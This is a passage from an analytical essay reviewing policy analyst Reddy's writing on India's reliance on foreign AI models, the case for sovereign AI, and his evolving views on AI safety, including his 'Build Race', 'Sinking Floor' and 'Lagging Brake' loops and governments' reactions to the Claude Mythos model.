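They expect gradual restrictions from late 2028, such as a six-month delay before China releases the weights of its best models. The date depends on how quickly the three changes happen. They think lock-in needs another 12 to 18 months at current growth rates, and they are least sure about saturation. Beijing has already begun preparing by proposing export controls on AI in October 2026. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (*The Straits Times*, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that China is showing it could cut off its open models without doing so now. Reddy's article in the *Indian Express* that month had a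 similar headline, "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall".

The three authors advise India to keep using models from several countries while building its own strength in applications, data, fine-tuning and the design of chips that run AI on devices.

Kotasthane takes a similar position in his April 2026 brief on chip sales to China, which gives his own view. He argues that American restrictions have held back China's chips without stopping its AI, and that India benefits from rival suppliers and should be cautious about endorsing the restrictions. He makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where he wants India to adapt reliable open models and run them on systems it controls.

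### The case for building at home

Konark Bhandari argues that India should ask what the world needs instead of which applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure. Mukherjee (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that India must own foundational technologies, with massive state support for research, or remain a permanent importer of AI. Some in government have agreed. The AI Now Institute quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a technology minister, as saying, "We are determined that we must have our own sovereign AI."

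The best evidence for this side is the June 2026 order, which showed that an Indian application running on an American company's servers can stop working overnight, however well it is engineered. The danger is greatest in cybersecurity. If other countries have a model that finds software flaws and India must wait months for an open equivalent, Indian systems are exposed during that time.

In the March post, Reddy wrote that his approach "might sound like giving up" but was not. He thought India's real opportunity was in using AI. He wrote this before the June order. In later work, he, Kotasthane and Pai argue that if China stopped releasing its best models, labs elsewhere would probably take over. They admit that this could take 12 to 18 months, which would give China real bargaining power.

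Building a frontier model in India wouldn't end the country's dependence either. As Gajendra points out, Sarvam trained its models on about 4,000 Nvidia chips that India can't manufacture. A government that can cut off access to a model can also refuse to sell the chips needed to train another. Running an open-weight model takes chips too, but it is far easier than building a frontier model, and the model keeps working if its developer changes policy. That makes Reddy's plan more practical for most uses. It doesn't solve the cybersecurity problem, because an older open model is a poor substitute when an attacker has a better one.

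## How does he treat AI risk and safety?

Reddy has written less about AI safety than about who controls AI, and his emphasis has shifted. In 2023 and 2024, he and four co-authors treated existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as a distraction from the power of large companies. In July 2026, writing alone, he asked why governments keep putting speed ahead of safety despite demands for restraint from civil society, regulators and some other governments.

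### "Speculative existential threats"

The earlier position comes from the Takshashila Institution's *A Pathway to AI Governance*. In a sidebar headed "AI Hype and Doomerism", the five authors accuse Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman of "hyping speculative existential threats" while calling for regulation. They side with experts who think the real risks are more immediate and come from concentrated market power and a lack of accountability.

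Reddy and his co-authors apply the same criticism to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Reddy and his co-authors adopt the reply of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the book project *AI Snake Oil*, who thought the letter exaggerated hypothetical risks and ignored people's over-reliance on inaccurate tools, the centralisation of power and near-term security problems.

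The Pathway group had reason to be suspicious because executives from Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for a new regulator and for licences covering the most powerful AI tools. Licences can keep newcomers out, and the group wanted to prevent early leaders from shaping the rules to suit themselves.

That argument works better against licences than against the pause. A pause would have hurt the leading labs most, because their rivals could have caught up, and Altman didn't sign the letter. The signatories also shared some of the group's concerns. They objected to unelected technology executives making such decisions for everyone, and they wanted independent audits and legal liability for harm. The six months were meant to give labs and outside experts time to write common safety rules. Even if the evidence for a threat is "speculative", the harm could still be severe, and governments routinely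 prepare for disasters they think unlikely. But nobody had a good way to verify a pause, and the labs carried on.

The Pathway paper proposes risk-based safety rules mainly for applications, where it follows the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this voluntary framework, an organisation decides who is responsible for a system, works out where it could cause harm, tests it and deals with the problems it finds. The paper adds regular consultation with developers, users and regulators, and periodic updates as the technology changes.

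The framework has since become an awkward choice. By the time Goswami, Reddy and their colleagues reviewed the events of 2025, the US government was revising it to remove guidance on bias, one of the harms the Pathway group cared about.

The group also doubted that AI models could keep growing, citing estimates that high-quality training text would run out by 2027. They expected diminishing returns from larger models. Anyone who expects progress to slow is likely to see dangerous systems as a distant problem. They mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking, mainly as a possible prize. If AGI promised clear geopolitical advantages, they wrote, a state might need to build larger models and far more computing capacity. Two years later, Reddy described the consequences of every state reasoning this way.

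### Three loops

Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, starts from "creative insecurity", a term he credits to Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. It refers to a situation where military or economic threats from abroad push rival groups within a country to set aside their differences and fund science and technology. Reddy thinks the major powers are in this situation now, and he uses a causal loop diagram to show how it both speeds up AI development and weakens international rules.

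Each arrow in such a diagram links two things that move either in the same direction or in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of opposite-direction arrows corrects itself, and any other loop reinforces itself.

Reddy calls the domestic loop the *Build Race*. A government that feels insecure adopts an industrial policy for AI. The policy attracts investment, which makes the country's AI more capable. Rival countries then feel less secure and do the same, so the first government feels insecure again. Each step reinforces the next, and nothing inside the loop slows it down. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma.

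The international loop is the *Sinking Floor*. Insecure states are less willing to accept binding commitments, so they reach weaker agreements and the whole system of rules loses credibility. The rules then reassure states less, which makes them more insecure. The loop has two opposite-direction arrows, from insecurity to willingness to commit and from reassurance to insecurity. They cancel out, so the loop reinforces itself. Reddy's evidence is the series of AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 through Seoul and Paris to Delhi in 2026, where he sees "broader declarations, thinner commitments".

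Only the *Lagging Brake* pushes the other way. AI causes visible harm, the public demands oversight, and governments pass effective rules. It works late because many harms take time to appear. Companies also weaken it by lobbying, which they can spend more on as investment grows. As capable models become cheap and common, thousands of organisations deploy them, and regulators find it harder to decide whom to regulate.

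Reddy thinks two things could change the outcome. One is a focusing event, a shock that makes a problem impossible to ignore before the usual harms have accumulated. His example is Mythos, the Anthropic model whose demonstrated ability to exploit software flaws on its own prompted governments to consider oversight before deployment. The other is better monitoring, so that regulators notice problems and respond sooner.

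He writes that reinforcing loops "can be flipped". This is possible in principle, since states that trust an agreement feel safer and may then accept a stronger one. But his two levers, monitoring and focusing events, both speed up the Lagging Brake, and neither directly reverses the other two loops. To reverse the Sinking Floor, states would need a way to check that their rivals are keeping their promises. Monitoring could provide this if it covered foreign labs, but Reddy presents it only as a way to respond faster. Monitoring is also the only one of the two that a government can use when it chooses, because nobody can schedule a focusing event.

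### How well the loops fit events

Reddy's causal loop diagram proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how strong each link is or how long the delays last, so it could fit almost any outcome. It could explain weak regulation as the race prevailing over the brake, or strict regulation as the brake finally working. His August 2026 paper with Kotasthane and Pai on Chinese models uses the same kind of diagram but is easier to prove wrong, because it gives a rough date for the restrictions it predicts.

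Reddy discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to copy-edit the post and brainstorm the diagram. He doesn't say which links came from the brainstorming. That matters little for the argument, since the links need evidence whoever thought of them, but the disclosure is useful, partly because his main example is another Anthropic model.

Taylor's book is about why some countries are better than others at science and technology. His theory fits the Build Race well, but Reddy appears to have extended it himself by using the same insecurity to explain weak international rules.

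He opens the post by saying the 2025 governance report found that every major power chose innovation over safety, but Goswami and colleagues wrote "innovation over accountability". The two ideas overlap, since the report counts required evaluations of AI systems as accountability, along with disclosure, licensing and penalties. But a country can invest in safety without holding anyone to account. India, for example, is setting up an AI Safety Institute while relying on companies to regulate themselves and disclose information voluntarily.

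With either word, "every major power" is too strong. The report's own country reviews describe a good deal of new regulation in 2025:

- **United States:** At least 27 states passed more than 70 AI-related laws. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid notice.
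- **China:** The legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law and strengthened its penalties. Regulators introduced labelling rules for AI-generated content and began to regulate chatbots that imitate people.
- **European Union:** The AI Act stayed in force, but more than 40 large European companies asked for a delay to its strictest requirements. The European Commission then proposed extending deadlines and dropping some obligations.

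The European case supports Reddy's point about lobbying. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also follows his Lagging Brake closely, since a visible harm led to public anger and then a law. But some American state laws, such as California's transparency rules for the most advanced models, address risks that have mostly not materialised yet, so legislators didn't always wait for harm. Reddy's account also omits that a national government can weaken AI regulation even without lobbying. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

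#### Who walked away in Paris

Reddy's strongest evidence for the Sinking Floor is "the two most capable states walking away in Paris", at the AI Action Summit of February 2025. If he means the United States and China, he is wrong about China. The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists China and the European Union as signatories, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. This also confirms that Goswami and colleagues were wrong about the EU.

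China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that his country was willing to work with others on AI security, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. China signed the summit's statement even though American restrictions on its chip supply gave it good reason to feel insecure. It risked little by signing, because the statement wasn't binding.

The refusals don't fit the loop neatly either. The German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", which is at least partly an economic objection. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Insecurity may have influenced both decisions, but Britain objected that the statement did too little.

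Reddy's point about thinner commitments is better supported. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to reliable information, but they accepted no new safety obligations. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, also reported that the summit sidelined discussions of AI risk.

#### What governments did about Mythos

The AI model Claude Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, according to Pradhan's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026). *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a brief by Reddy's colleagues Goswami, Das and Sharma, cites Anthropic's account that engineers with no formal security training used the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. ThePrint's *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed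 the US* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with the heads of America's largest banks.

This supports Reddy's claim that a shock can shorten the delay, because the alarm came before any known disaster. But India's main response was to ask for access to the model. The US order of June had already cut off foreign access to Mythos 5. In July 2026, India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government was discussing access with Anthropic and the US authorities, according to the news agency IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). India's cybersecurity agency was testing software with substitute models that offered about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

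India had good defensive reasons for its request, but one government restricted a powerful model and another tried harder to get it, which looks more like the Build Race than the Lagging Brake. In his post, Reddy doesn't consider that a focusing event might intensify the race he wants it to interrupt.

Evidence on monitoring is scarcer and mostly discouraging. Goswami and colleagues found that India's governance plans lacked dedicated enforcement funding and that Chinese regulators still had little technical ability to review the most advanced models.

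### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The clearest change is where Reddy sees risk. The Pathway paper proposed risk-based rules for applications of AI, such as its use in a hospital or bank. In the 2026 post, he treats a model's capabilities as themselves a reason for oversight, even before anyone builds an application with it. He also takes Anthropic's warning largely at face value. Prakash (2026), another Indian policy analyst, responded to the same model in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* much as the Pathway group had responded to Altman and Musk.

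His view on the timing of regulation has also changed. In 2025, he and Shambhavi Naik recommended tightening rules gradually. "The Lagging Brake" describes what can go wrong when the technology advances faster than the evidence.

Reddy still distrusts corporate influence. The Pathway group feared that companies would ask for rules that shut out competitors, while in 2026 he worried that they would lobby to weaken rules. The same company could do both. His account of a race that its participants can't easily stop resembles the pause letter's, but the letter's signatories worried about competing labs, while he worries about competing states.

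Reddy doesn't say in any of this that he has changed his mind. His post doesn't mention human extinction or losing control of AI, and software vulnerabilities fit among the near-term security risks that the Pathway group already wanted taken seriously. The earlier paper also had five authors, so its dismissive tone may not have been his.

His colleagues' brief on Mythos doesn't settle the question. They thank him in the online version for "multiple rounds of review", but a reviewer may not agree with everything in a paper. The Takshashila Institution also lists an article called "How India should prepare for the Mythos era" without naming an author, and no public source shows that Reddy wrote it.

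He has yet to reconcile his concern about safety with his support for open-weight models. The Pathway group acknowledged that misuse is harder to control when a model is fully open, and he makes a similar point in his 2026 post about capable models spreading to thousands of deployers. Any check on an open model as capable as Mythos would have to come before release, and Indian regulators can't inspect the Chinese labs that build most of the best open models.
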